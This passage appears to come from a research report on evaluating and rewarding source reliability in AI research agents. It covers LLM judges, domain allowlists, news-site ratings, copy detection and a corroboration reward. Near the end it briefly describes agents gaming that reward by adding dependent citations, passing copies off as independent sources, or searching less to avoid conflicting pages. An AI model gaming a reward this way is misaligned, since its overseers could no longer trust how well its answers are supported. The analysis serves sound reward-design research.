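Jin and colleagues checked the judge on only 45 pages, which two graduate students had graded. They say its errors stay within 0.5 points on every criterion, but they report errors above 0.5 for relevance, ownership and freshness. The examples in the judge's prompts seem to come from the same 45 pages, so errors on new pages may be larger.

The error of 0.91 for freshness is large on a five-point scale. The judge's freshness scores average 4.4 across the 12 systems in the study. If the human scores had the same average, a judge that gave every page a 5 without reading it would have a mean error of 0.6. The 0.91 error gives only a rough idea of how well a model can date a page, because judging whether a page is current includes reading its date but isn't quite the same task.

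Jin and colleagues used the judge to score 3,996 sources that the 12 systems returned for 100 questions:

| Rank | System | Total out of 100 | Accuracy | Freshness | Domain authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5 | 89.1 | 4.77 | 4.49 | 4.74 |
| 2 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 83.4 | 4.51 | 4.18 | 4.33 |
| 3 | Gensee | 81.8 | 4.43 | 4.34 | 4.10 |
| 4 | GPT-4o | 81.5 | 4.21 | 4.52 | 4.18 |
| 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.3 | 4.22 | 4.45 | 4.08 |
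| 6 | Exa | 80.1 | 4.12 | 4.35 | 4.24 |
| 7 | Google Search | 79.9 | 4.22 | 4.06 | 4.23 |
| 8 | Gemini 3 Pro | 79.4 | 4.13 | 4.74 | 3.99 |
| 9 | Gemini 3 Flash | 79.0 | 4.10 | 4.46 | 3.96 |
| 10 | Perplexity Sonar Pro | 78.5 | 4.08 | 4.36 | 4.18 |
| 11 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.3 | 4.00 | 4.45 | 4.06 |
| 12 | Tavily | 78.3 | 4.07 | 4.45 | 4.16 |

GPT-5's lead is probably real, because GPT-5 also had the fewest suitability failures in CiteTrace, and Grok 4.1 Fast came next among the models that both studies tested. But both scoring systems favour official sources by design, and GPT-5 cites many of them, so this agreement is weaker evidence.

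The other ten systems are within 3.5 points of each other, which is less than 0.2 on the five-point scale. Random errors partly cancel out over the roughly 330 pages per system, but a consistent preference by the grader for institutional websites, for example, would not. A reward would have to score a single report with perhaps a dozen sources, so random errors would matter much more.

Jin and colleagues also conclude that a good search tool can substitute for reasoning, because DeepSeek's plain chat model with Gensee scored slightly higher than its reasoning model with the bottom-ranked Tavily. However, when their published scores are weighted as in the main ranking, the chat model gets 85.4 and the reasoning model 85.6, so the two are practically tied. The corresponding author works for GenseeAI, the company behind the third-ranked tool.

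### Signs of machine writing

A detector of machine-written text estimates whether a person or a machine wrote a page, which is at best loosely related to whether the page is correct. SourceBench comes closest to using machine authorship as a signal of reliability, as it gives the lowest author score to a fake persona or an AI-generated portrait. None of SourceBench, DREAM and AuthorityBench tests a text detector or gives an error rate for one.

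Even a fairly accurate detector of machine-written text could be unhelpful if most pages are human-written. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 pages are machine-written, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the human-written pages. It flags 45 machine-written pages and about 48 human-written ones, so more than half of the flagged pages are false alarms. These error rates are invented, and a designer would need to measure the real ones on text from current models and on the kinds of pages agents cite, since formulaic official documents might trigger more false alarms than informal blog posts.

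### Was a better source available?

A blog may be a poor source when an official document gives the same fact, but a reasonable one when nothing else exists. A score based only on the cited page would be the same in both cases. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) therefore rates citations against the retrieved pool, meaning all the pages or passages that the search returned. In the paper's example, an answer about inertia cites the script of a science-fiction film even though a physics book is in the pool. The script supports the sentence, so the citation passes an ordinary support check, but CiteEval should rate it lower because the pool contains a better source.

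Human annotators first decided whether each sentence needed a citation to the pool. This excluded sentences that only repeated the question, reasoned from earlier sentences or came from the model's own knowledge. The annotators then listed changes that would improve the citations and rated the originals from 1 to 5. Among other changes, they could mark a citation as "substandard" if another source was more helpful, and add the better source as a "refinement".

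The annotators worked on 1,200 answers from four models, each based on ten passages. They kept 67.8% of citations unchanged. Substandard citations accounted for only 1.3% of their decisions, refinements for 1.4%, and adding missing evidence for 11.3%. The low rate of substandard citations may not hold on the open web, because many of the passages came from Wikipedia, where alternatives have similar standing, and the answers came from older models that saw only a short, fixed list. "More helpful" is also a broader criterion than "more reliable".

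Xu and colleagues automated the process with GPT-4o. Its ratings of individual sentences correlated with the human ratings at 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the best support-based measure. When they counted only sentences with citations, the correlation fell to 0.47, which suggests that much of the agreement came from spotting missing citations. Because so few human edits concerned a better source, neither figure shows whether GPT-4o can recognize one.

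The method needs a record of what the agent found. An audit of a finished commercial product, such as CiteTrace, usually doesn't have one, but a training system such as DR Tulu's already stores every text that the agent's tools return. But the judge would have to read much more than in CiteEval, which uses ten short passages per question, because a research agent can make ten tool calls that each return several texts.

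In the tram example, the comparison works if the agent writes the correct 14 km and cites a blog while the agency's page is also in the pool. The judge can then recommend the agency's page as a better citation for the same sentence. If the agent writes 17 km and cites the content farm, the agency's page can't replace the citation because it contradicts the sentence. CiteEval's list of changes has no entry for a claim that a better source contradicts, so a judge that follows the list literally could still give the false claim full marks. A designer would have to add that case and tell the judge which source to prefer. If the agent's searches never found the agency's page, the pool would contain nothing to reveal the error.

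## What do lists of approved domains solve, and what do they cost?

A designer can decide in advance which websites an agent may use, so that a grader doesn't have to judge every page. An allowlist names the only permitted domains, and a blocklist names forbidden ones. Checking an address against a list takes almost no computation, and a content farm can't get onto an allowlist by adding an author biography and some references. But an allowlist screens pages by domain rather than content, so it excludes good pages on unlisted sites and still lets in bad pages on listed ones.

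### Where a list can act

A designer can apply a list of approved domains in the search tool during training, in the reward calculation, or in the finished product. The agent learns something different in each case.

If the training search tool returns only listed domains, the agent never encounters a content farm. None of its attempts can cite one, so GRPO, which learns from differences between attempts, can't teach the agent to avoid them. The agent learns to search a clean collection, and perhaps to trust whatever a search returns. That is fine if the product searches the same collection, but if it searches the open web, the agent will have had no practice rejecting bad pages. DeepRubric's agent, which trained without live search, is close to this case.

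*Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a research agent whose developers had a team select more than 600 authoritative sites, including government domains and academic platforms, and indexed them separately from the rest of the web. When two pages are about equally relevant, the one from an authoritative site ranks higher. The report presents this index as part of the system's architecture. Its account of reinforcement learning mentions web retrieval but not the index, so the report doesn't provide evidence about training on curated results.

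The developers did give the agent practice with a different kind of failure by keeping some example rollouts in which it recovered after a tool returned an error or no results. A designer could also include rollouts with misleading pages, for instance ones in which the agent opens a content farm, finds a better source and drops the content farm's figure.

When the list is applied in the reward calculation, the agent can still search freely, but the code gives no credit for support from unlisted domains. In the tram report, citing the content farm for the false length of 17 km would earn a citation reward of 0.73 instead of 0.93. The agent sees bad pages and has a reason to pass over them. But if the list omits the city's transport agency because its compilers have never heard of it, a report that cites the agency for the correct 14 km also gets 0.73. The agent learns which domains earn credit,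 which may or may not help it judge an unlisted site.

*Careful Queries, Credible Results* (2025) rewards its agent, WebFilter, for using search operators such as "site:", which restricts results to one domain. The prompt includes an instruction to prefer trusted domains, with wikipedia.org and gov.cn as examples. In effect, the agent writes a small allowlist for each query. But the operator works equally well with a content farm's domain, so using it doesn't guarantee a good source.

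In a finished product, a domain filter changes what the agent can find but not the agent itself, so the protection ends when someone switches the filter off. A customer can use one list for medical questions and another for tax law, and can correct either the same day.

### Filters in the OpenAI and Anthropic search tools

According to OpenAI's *Web search* documentation, a developer can allow up to 100 domains or block up to 100, and each entry also covers its subdomains. The sample request, about a diabetes drug, allows five medical sites and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. A hundred entries are plenty for a question like that, but too few for even the 600 sites in Step-DeepResearch's index.

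The tool can also return every address it consulted, so developers can check the filter. One developer who checked reported on OpenAI's forum, in *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, that blocked domains still turned up in 13 of 213 tests. This is a single unconfirmed report, but the check is easy enough to be worth repeating.

Anthropic's *Web search tool* accepts an allowlist or a blocklist, but returns an error if a request contains both. Administrators can also restrict the domains for a whole organization. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, an entry for search can include a path, such as example.com/blog, so a developer can exclude one section of a site. The separate tool for fetching a page matches only whole domains, so an entry with a path never matches anything. If a developer blocks a newspaper's advertising section by its path, that section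 stays out of the search results, but the agent could still fetch a page from it if a user supplied the address.

Putting the list in the prompt is a much weaker measure. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, studied an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. They had Gemini 3 Pro answer 287 questions with and without the prompt's section on source selection, which included a list of trusted domains. Listed domains received 21% of citations with the section and 12% without it. These figures measure compliance with the list rather than source quality, since an unlisted site may be good. A developer who relies on such a prompt should expect most citations to come from unlisted domains.

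### How much a list discards

Suppose an agent's searches return 100 candidate pages. Forty are on approved domains, and 36 of those are reliable. Of the other 60 pages, 30 are reliable. Restricting the agent to approved domains raises the share of reliable pages from 66% to 90%, but it discards 30 of the 66 reliable pages.

For comparison, suppose a blocklist catches 20 of the 34 unreliable pages and wrongly removes two reliable ones. In the last row, the owners of ten blocked pages have moved them to new domains. All of these numbers are invented.

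| Rule | Pages left | Reliable pages left | Reliable share | Reliable pages lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 100 | 66 | 66% | 0 |
| Allowlist | 40 | 36 | 90% | 30 |
| Blocklist | 78 | 64 | 82% | 2 |
| Blocklist, ten pages moved | 88 | 64 | 73% | 2 |

The blocklist loses far fewer good pages, but it needs constant maintenance because new domains are cheap to register. The agent loses little if the 30 pages excluded by the allowlist only repeat information in the 36 remaining pages. But if one of the 30 is the only page that gives the tram line's length, the agent can't answer the question.

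Einarsson and colleagues measured such a trade-off by comparing open web search with an allowlist that amounts to a single website. The site is an archive of about 670 expert-written articles that nobody had updated since 2013. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed the answers and flagged unfit sources.

| | Curated archive | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answers reviewed | 262 | 187 |
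| Evaluations that found the question answered | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Rated accurate, all evaluations | 71% | 81% |
| Rated accurate, if the question was answered | 89% | 85% |
| Rated publishable with minor edits, if the question was answered | 87% | 72% |

In 87% of the archive answers that failed to address the question, the model said that the archive had nothing suitable. This is better for a reader than an invented answer, but it would still lose points under a training rubric that requires the missing fact. When the archive did cover a question, its answers were clearly more publishable than those from the web, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

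The 6% and 35% are not directly comparable because reviewers could flag archive articles only as outdated, but could flag web pages as untrustworthy or irrelevant. An archive frozen in 2013 is also an extreme case for questions about a 2026 referendum. A list of several hundred current sites would let an agent answer more questions, but would probably also let in more weak pages.

### How far the rating lists agree

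Many allowlists and blocklists start from ratings of news sites. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* describes two of the most widely used rating systems. NewsGuard scores sites out of 100 on nine criteria, such as whether they correct errors and separate news from opinion, and treats sites that score below 60 as unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) grades sites' factual reporting on a ten-point scale.

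Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings, including these two. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers filled gaps in the ratings with statistical estimates, then combined them into one score from 0 to 1 for 11,520 domains. The score is based on the component that best captured what the ratings had in common, which explained 68% of their variance. NewsGuard doesn't allow others to publish combined scores based on its ratings, so the public version leaves its ratings out. None of the other sets covered even half of the domains, so many of the values behind the combined score are estimates.

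The table shows some of their examples. "Fact-checkers" are professionals who rated 60 sites for an earlier study, and Ad Fontes is another rating organization.

| Site | MBFC | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA Today | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
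| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The raters agree fairly well on how sites rank, but they agree less on which sites pass the cut-off that a list needs. With a cut-off of 0.60, the fact-checkers would reject the *Chicago Tribune* and Common Dreams, while MBFC would accept both. Of the sites the fact-checkers rated, 80% fall below 0.60, compared with 29% of those Ad Fontes rated. Part of that gap exists because the fact-checkers rated mostly weak sites.

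### Sites that nobody has rated

Even when raters agree, a list needs a rule for sites they haven't rated. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) describes a system entered in TREC 2025, a research evaluation of search systems. One of the system's filters keeps the top three documents that are relevant and have a score of at least 0.7 in Lin and colleagues' dataset. A domain that isn't in the dataset gets a score of 0, the same as Natural News, the lowest-rated site in Lin and colleagues' examples. The transport agency would probably get a 0 too.

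Blocklists have the opposite problem, since an unreliable site passes if it isn't listed. One of the six sets, the Iffy index, contains only unreliable sites, so Lin and colleagues gave every site missing from it a 1. The site whatdoesitmean.com got a 1 this way, although MBFC scored it 0.11 and the fact-checkers gave it 0.

Some kinds of sites are more likely than others to lack ratings. News raters have little reason to review a specialist's blog, yet Anthropic's testers judged that its agents had wrongly passed over some personal blogs. New sites have to wait for a review. MBFC concentrates on English-language sources, so a list built from it will include few sources for a country like Iceland. Open search can also miss good local sources. Across 287 web answers, the Icelandic system never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source.

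Ratings also go out of date. Lin and colleagues collected NewsGuard's scores in September 2022, and sites may have changed owners or lost their editors since then. They suggest recalculating the combined scores regularly, which would also reveal sites in decline. But this works only if the original raters keep reviewing the sites, and that ongoing work is easy to overlook when a list is compiled only once.

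These losses may be acceptable for questions on which official sources are usually right. Yao and colleagues' experiment supports this, since filtering by authority improved answers to contested yes/no questions. A list works less well for a research agent that takes questions on any subject, because the agent will often need sites that the list's compilers didn't anticipate.

### The charge of political bias

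Critics accuse the compilers of these lists of political bias. In the United States the charge comes mainly from conservatives, who say that NewsGuard and similar organizations rate right-wing sites unfairly low. An agent trained on a biased list would carry the bias into reports on every subject, and readers would not see the sources the list excluded.

Lin and colleagues' results partly answer the charge of bias. Raters who use different criteria put sites in a similar order, which suggests that they detect real differences in journalistic standards. Combining the ratings also reduces the effect of any bias specific to one organization. The low scores aren't confined to the right, since the liberal site Daily Kos has a combined score of 0.41, below the conservative Daily Caller's 0.47. But Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by all the raters would remain in the combined score,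 so the raters' agreement is a much better answer to the charge against a single company than to the charge against the whole profession.

The Icelandic study raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Only two of the news outlets the system cited have nationalist-leaning audiences, and the reviewers flagged both. One of them, Útvarp Saga, drew more flags than any other outlet. The reviewers could see each source's name, so a critic could attribute this to the reviewers' politics. Einarsson and colleagues point to a national survey in which few respondents considered the heavily flagged outlets independent of political interests. The survey is useful evidence from outside the review, but it measured perceived independence rather than accuracy.

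A more direct test would remove the publishers' names from a sample of articles and have people with different political views check the facts. The charge of bias would be much weaker if the error rates matched the ratings, but critics would have a strong case if sites with low ratings made no more errors than the others. The test would be expensive because it needs many articles per site, but it would measure factual accuracy, which a training reward is supposed to promote.

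### Untrusted pages on trusted domains

Even an unbiased, up-to-date list approves whole domains, and pages within a domain can vary widely in quality. Lin and colleagues describe this as a limitation of every domain-level rating. A respected newspaper also publishes opinion, and a poor site may reprint accurate Associated Press articles.

A single rating would make little sense for YouTube, Medium, Blogspot or WordPress, since anyone can publish on them. Lin and colleagues left these sites out of their analysis because they aren't normally considered news sites. Designers disagree about Wikipedia, which WebFilter's prompt recommends and OpenAI's sample code blocks. A list that approves a forum or wiki also lets through any text planted there.

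Some newspapers and educational sites rent sections of their domains to outside companies, which publish pages such as product reviews or discount codes there. These pages benefit from the host's standing in search results. Google calls this site reputation abuse when the aim is to exploit the host's ranking, and has had a policy against it since 2024. The policy covers manipulation of search rankings rather than accuracy, so an accurate page can violate it. An agent that searches through Google may benefit from the enforcement, but a plain list of domains doesn't distinguish a rented page from the newspaper's own reporting. A developer who knew about the rented section could exclude it from search with a path filter like Anthropic's.

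**Expired domains.** When an organization stops paying for its web address, someone else can buy it, and an old allowlist will still approve it. Google has a separate policy against buyers who use an old domain's reputation to promote worthless content. Suppose the tram project had its own website, the address lapsed after the line opened, and the owner of the content farm bought it and published the 17 km figure there. The report that cites the page would get the full 0.93 again. Checking for changes of ownership can reduce this risk, but it adds to the upkeep.

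Using a list in a reward also makes the listed domains more valuable to people who want to influence AI answers, and their value rises as more developers share the list. A company that can't get its own site approved has a reason to buy an expired domain that is still on the list, or to rent a section of an approved newspaper's site.

### Publishers that keep crawlers out

Some reliable pages never reach the agent, even when their domains are on the list, because their publishers disallow AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as classified by MBFC. Site owners use robots.txt to state which crawlers may visit which pages, but compliance is voluntary.

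Among sites with a valid file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. Popularity doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two groups also differed among less popular sites.

Some crawlers matter more than others for research agents. OpenAI's GPTBot collects training data, while ChatGPT-User opens pages in response to users' requests. By May 2025, about 45% of the reputable sites barred ChatGPT-User, but each AI crawler was barred by fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites.

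If these rates held for the 100 candidate pages, with 45% of the reliable pages and 5% of the unreliable ones inaccessible, roughly 36 reliable and 32 unreliable pages would remain. The reliable share would fall from 66% to 53% before any list or reward applied. An allowlist would then leave about 24 pages instead of 40, because the well-known publishers it favours are the most likely to be missing. An agent trained on that pool would find the content farm's figure more easily than the newspaper's, even if the reward treated both sources fairly.

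The real effect could be much smaller. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues recorded the requests in the files, not whether crawlers obey them, and did not measure what agents retrieve. Some AI companies also pay publishers for access. The researchers also tested which sites actually refuse visitors, and found that 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused one that identified itself as Anthropic's ClaudeBot. For an older identifier, Anthropic-AI, the rates were 18.0% and 10.2%. A developer can measure the effect on a particular agent by logging its failed page requests and comparing the ratings of the sites that refuse with those of the sites that respond.

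## Can agreement between sources replace a judgement of reliability?

A list of domains doesn't help with a site that nobody has rated, but an agent can still compare the site's claims with those of other sites. If three websites that gathered their information separately all give a tram line's length as 14 km, the figure is probably right, even if little is known about any of them. This only works if the sources are independent, and many web pages are copies of other pages.

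### What agreement is worth

Suppose a claim has two possible answers, equally likely at the outset, and n sources all give the same one. If each source is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives

probability that the shared answer is right = pⁿ / (pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ).

Here pⁿ is the chance that all the sources are right, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all of them are wrong.

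| Sources that agree | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.999 |

When three independent sources that are each right 70% of the time agree on an answer, the probability that it is correct rises from 0.70 to 0.93. If two of the three copied the first, it stays at 0.70. Agreement is no evidence for an answer if the sources do no better than a coin toss, and it is evidence against the answer if they are usually wrong. Anyone who applies the formula therefore needs at least a rough estimate of p, which is a judgement of reliability.

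Even a suspicion of copying removes much of the benefit of agreement. A 10% chance that the second and third sources copied the first lowers the probability from 0.93 to 0.87, and a 50% chance lowers it to 0.76.

Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. If ten wrong lengths for the tram line are equally likely, two independent sources with p = 0.7 that give the same length are right with probability 0.98, because they would rarely make the same mistake. By the same reasoning, two pages that share an unusual wrong figure probably got it from the same place.

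### Estimating accuracy and copying from the claims

When nobody knows how accurate the sources are, a program can estimate their accuracy from how often they agree. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) reviews methods that resolve conflicts between sources while estimating the reliability of each one. An early example is TruthFinder, by Yin, Han and Yu, which treats a website as trustworthy if it states many true facts, and a fact as probably true if trustworthy websites state it. Because each estimate depends on the other, the program starts by trusting all sites equally and updates the two estimates in turn until they barely change.

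Copying can mislead such a program, because if enough sites repeat a false figure, they all look accurate. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava addressed this in 2009 by estimating which sources copy. *Data Fusion* (2015) defines copying broadly enough to include two sources that take the same data from a third. Two newspapers that print the same agency story therefore count as copying, even if neither has seen the other's version.

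*Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) explains that shared mistakes are the main evidence that one source copied another. Suppose two sites are each right 70% of the time, there are ten equally likely wrong values for each fact, and a copier takes 80% of its facts from the other site. Compared with independence, copying makes it only 1.3 times as likely that both sites give the right value, but 27 times as likely that both give the same wrong value. These ratios multiply across facts, so a few shared mistakes can be enough to identify copying. In the paper's example, ten sources list the capitals of five US states. The calculated probability that two of them are independent is 0.00004, while for another pair it is 0.79.

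Identifying a shared mistake requires knowing which values are wrong, so the program estimates which values are true, how accurate each source is and which sources copy, revising all three in repeated rounds. It also needs many facts that both sources report. A research agent might use a particular content farm only once, for a single figure, which is too little data for this test. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) shows that the early work dealt with structured data, which is easier to compare than pages of prose.

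*SLiMFast* (2015) modelled copying between online news portals, which improved accuracy when the program had very little training data. The strongest signs of copying were between portals that covered the same region or subject. Such portals also have more opportunities to make the same mistake independently, so this only suggests copying.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, applied truth discovery to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Their system answers a set of test questions once per source, using only that source's documents, and then estimates reliability as follows:

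1. Every source starts with a weight of 1.
2. For each question, the system adds up the weights behind each answer and picks the answer with the highest total.
3. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the winning ones, leaving out questions on which it has nothing relevant.
4. Its new weight is N × reliability − 1, where N is the number of sources. The system returns to step 2 until the weights stop changing.

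For each question, Hwang and colleagues' system consults only a few of the most reliable sources that have relevant documents. They report that this consistently beat methods that ignore differences in reliability. They ran these comparisons on simulated sources, and their method has no step for detecting copies.

For example, suppose five sources answer 200 questions. Two official sites are always right, and three content farms copy one another and are right 60% of the time. Whenever the two groups disagree, the content farms win by three votes to two. The system then rates the content farms as 100% reliable and the official sites as 60% reliable, so each content farm gets a weight of 4 and each official site a weight of 2. In the next round the content farms win by 12 to 4, so further rounds don't correct the mistake.

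### How common copies are, and whether models notice them

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contains only 28% of the collection, so many counterparts must be missing. Of 150 matched pairs they labelled with an AI assistant's help, 52 were the same agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were syndicated and 8 reproduced the same press release. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages, but removing that text hardly changed the overall share.

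Reworded copies are much harder to find. The text-matching program caught 92% of reprints with light edits, but none of the 600 articles that three language models had rewritten. The sample was collected before machine rewriting became cheap, so it is weak evidence of how common such copies are now.

Metales and colleagues then tested whether language models treat copies as separate confirmations. They showed four judges 80 false claims about invented people, so the judges couldn't check the claims from memory. The table gives the share that each judge accepted.

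| Judge | One report | Three identical copies | Three differently worded reports | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models were much more likely to believe a claim when they saw three copies of a report instead of one, and a note labelling the copies as one source made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled copies better, since its rise in acceptance from 64% with one report to 76% with three copies was not statistically significant. But with the note, it rejected every claim, including true ones. It would have accepted about 64% if it had treated the copies as a single report, so the note seems to have worked as a general warning.

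These models are small or fairly old by late 2026. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models it tested gave exact repeats much less weight than their responses to single messages would predict. Reworded copies are probably a bigger risk than exact ones. Three of the four judges accepted at least 97% of the false claims when the reports were worded differently, though nothing in those reports showed whether they were independent.

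To detect reworded copies, Metales and colleagues compared the names, dates, numbers and quotations in pairs of articles. Their program treats the later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of these items are new. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, and 74% when phi4 was told to add invented details. It wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports, but it recognized only 17% of pairs in which journalists had worked from the same source. An agency story with two added local quotes can look like independent reporting.

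The programs were still useful as a filter. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and used the programs to show phi4 only the earliest report from each group of detected copies. Without the filter, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims. With it, phi4 accepted 9% for plain copies, 14% for rewrites and 34% for rewrites with invented details. The filter also reduced the share of true claims phi4 accepted by 2.4 percentage points. It can't help when separate sources coordinate on the same false claim without copying, which Metales and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

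Asking more judges has a similar weakness. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) describes an experiment by Kohli in which nine leading models from seven families together provided about as much information as two independent votes. The task was to decide whether one text follows from another, which is close to what a citation-support judge does. If each judge is right 70% of the time, nine independent votes for the same answer would make that answer 99.95% likely to be right, but two would make it only 84% likely.

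*Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a system that does not count corroboration when the supporting evidence passed through the same model family or came from the same upstream source. It correctly rejected corroboration in all eight control cases, including those two. The tests mainly show that the rules work as written when the system has a record of where each claim came from, which web pages rarely provide.

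### A reward for independent support

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) turned these ideas into a training reward in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*. Their judge reads the question, the retrieved pool and the answer with its citations. It works through up to six checks, called layers, and stops at the first one the answer fails. The answer's label is the number of that layer, or 7 if the answer passes every check it reaches. The reward is (label − 1) / 6.

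The third layer concerns a page's evidence root, which is the original observation or document its information comes from. The table applies the labels to the tram line, which is really 14 km long.

| Label | Why the answer stops there | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main claim has no relevant citation | Gives the length without a source | 0 |
| 2 | Only one cited source supports the claim | Cites the agency's report alone | 0.17 |
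| 3 | All the supporting sources share one evidence root | Cites two news sites that took the length from the report | 0.33 |
| 4 | The answer ignores a conflict in the pool | Cites two independent pages for 17 km and omits the agency's 14 km | 0.50 |
| 5 | It misstates what the sources agree on, or doesn't attribute a conflict | "Sources differ on the length" | 0.67 |
| 6 | It weighs conflicting sources badly | Attributes both figures, then trusts an old blog over the agency | 0.83 |
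| 7 | It passes every check it reaches | Attributes both figures and explains why the agency's is better | 1.00 |

An ordinary citation-support reward would give full marks to the example with label 4, because both cited pages support the false figure. Here the judge also looks at pages the agent retrieved but didn't cite, so the agent loses half the reward for the omission.

To judge independence, the model groups the cited pages by root. The prompt tells it to look for near-identical text, the same specific numbers or quotations, and phrases such as "according to AP". Separate interviews, measurements or datasets count as different roots, even if they concern the same event. Identical numbers are weak evidence of copying when they are correct, since two careful measurements of the line should both give 14 km. The copy test shows that only shared mistakes are strong evidence of copying.

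Zhao and colleagues applied the checks to 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, all of which had already passed an automatic correctness check. Of these, 85 (33.2%) showed false corroboration, citing several pages that shared one root. Another 23 had no valid citation, 4 relied on a single source, 32 ignored a conflict and 27 failed a later check. The remaining 85 passed every check.

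False corroboration was by far the most common failure. Among the 229 answers that cited at least two supporting sources, 37% lacked independent support. The audit shows that citations can make a correct answer look better supported than it is. It doesn't show that false corroboration misled users, because the answers had passed the correctness check.

Only 27 of the 256 real answers failed at the fifth or sixth layer, too few to teach a reward model to recognize such failures, so Zhao and colleagues constructed examples for training and testing. They rewrote answers to real questions and, where necessary, added documents to the retrieved pool. At first, a simple rule based on date format, clean text and length identified 90.5% of the added documents with no false positives, so a model could have used these clues instead of learning to judge the evidence. After the researchers matched the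 documents' style to the rest of the pool, the rule identified none of them.

Training a four-billion-parameter model, first to imitate a larger model's judgments and then with GRPO, raised its accuracy on the 1,160 test examples from 38.3% to 83.9%. GLM-5.3-Flash, which is 80 times larger, reached 86.6% but used 6.4 times as many tokens. The small model uses little enough compute to score every rollout. But the test examples were constructed the same way as the training data, so its accuracy on ordinary answers could be lower.

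Zhao and colleagues then used this model as the only reward for training Qwen3-8B. They fixed the questions, searches and retrieved pages in advance, so Qwen3-8B wrote only the final answer. A separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled its answers to 512 questions. After 200 training steps, the mean label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers labelled 5 to 7 rose from 19.1% to 40.2%.

| Label | Answers before training | Answers after training |
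|---|---|---|
| 1 | 186 | 20 |
| 2 | 42 | 4 |
| 3 | 123 | 172 |
| 4 | 63 | 110 |
| 5 | 53 | 123 |
| 6 | 20 | 33 |
| 7 | 25 | 50 |

Much of the improvement came from learning to cite at all. More than a third of the original answers had no valid citation, compared with 4% after training. Among answers with a valid citation, the mean label rose only from 3.88 to 4.32. If cited answers had still averaged 3.88 after training, the overall mean would have risen to about 3.77, roughly two thirds of the actual gain.

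False corroboration rose from 24% to 34% of all answers, partly because many more answers cited at least two supporting sources. Among those answers, the share without independent support fell from 43% to 35%, so the agent improved modestly on this point.

The reward scale may explain some of the remaining failures. If the agency's report is the only root in the pool, an answer that cites it alone earns 0.17. Also citing a news site that copied the figure raises the reward to 0.33, although the copy adds no evidence. The number of single-source answers fell from 42 to 4 during training, as one would expect if the agent had learned to add a second citation whether or not it was independent.

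Zhao and colleagues call the highest label that a truthful answer could earn its "honest ceiling". When all the support in a pool comes from one root, this ceiling is 3. A higher label would mean that the judge had made a mistake or that the agent had learned to pass off copies as independent sources. They describe sorting the evaluation questions by this ceiling but don't report how many answers exceeded it. That number would help show how much of the gain is genuine.

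### Independent sources can share an error

Because the pages were fixed, the experiment doesn't show how the reward would affect searching. With live search, an agent could raise its score by finding a second source that is really independent, which is what a designer would want. It could also raise its score by searching less, so that no conflicting page entered the pool.

Zhao and colleagues say their score measures how an answer uses the retrieved pages, not whether the answer is correct, and should be used alongside a check of the answer. They don't claim that training made the answers more accurate. Their data are mostly Chinese and come from one service, so the 33.2% figure may not hold for other agents.

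A widely repeated error can still earn full marks. When the sources agree, the judge skips the sixth layer, the only one that considers their authority. Suppose many residents wrongly believe that the tram line is 17 km long, and two bloggers each ask a different resident. The blogs have separate roots, so an answer that cites both for 17 km gets a 7 if no page in the pool disagrees. Although the bloggers worked separately, their errors are not independent as the formula requires, because both depend on the same local belief.

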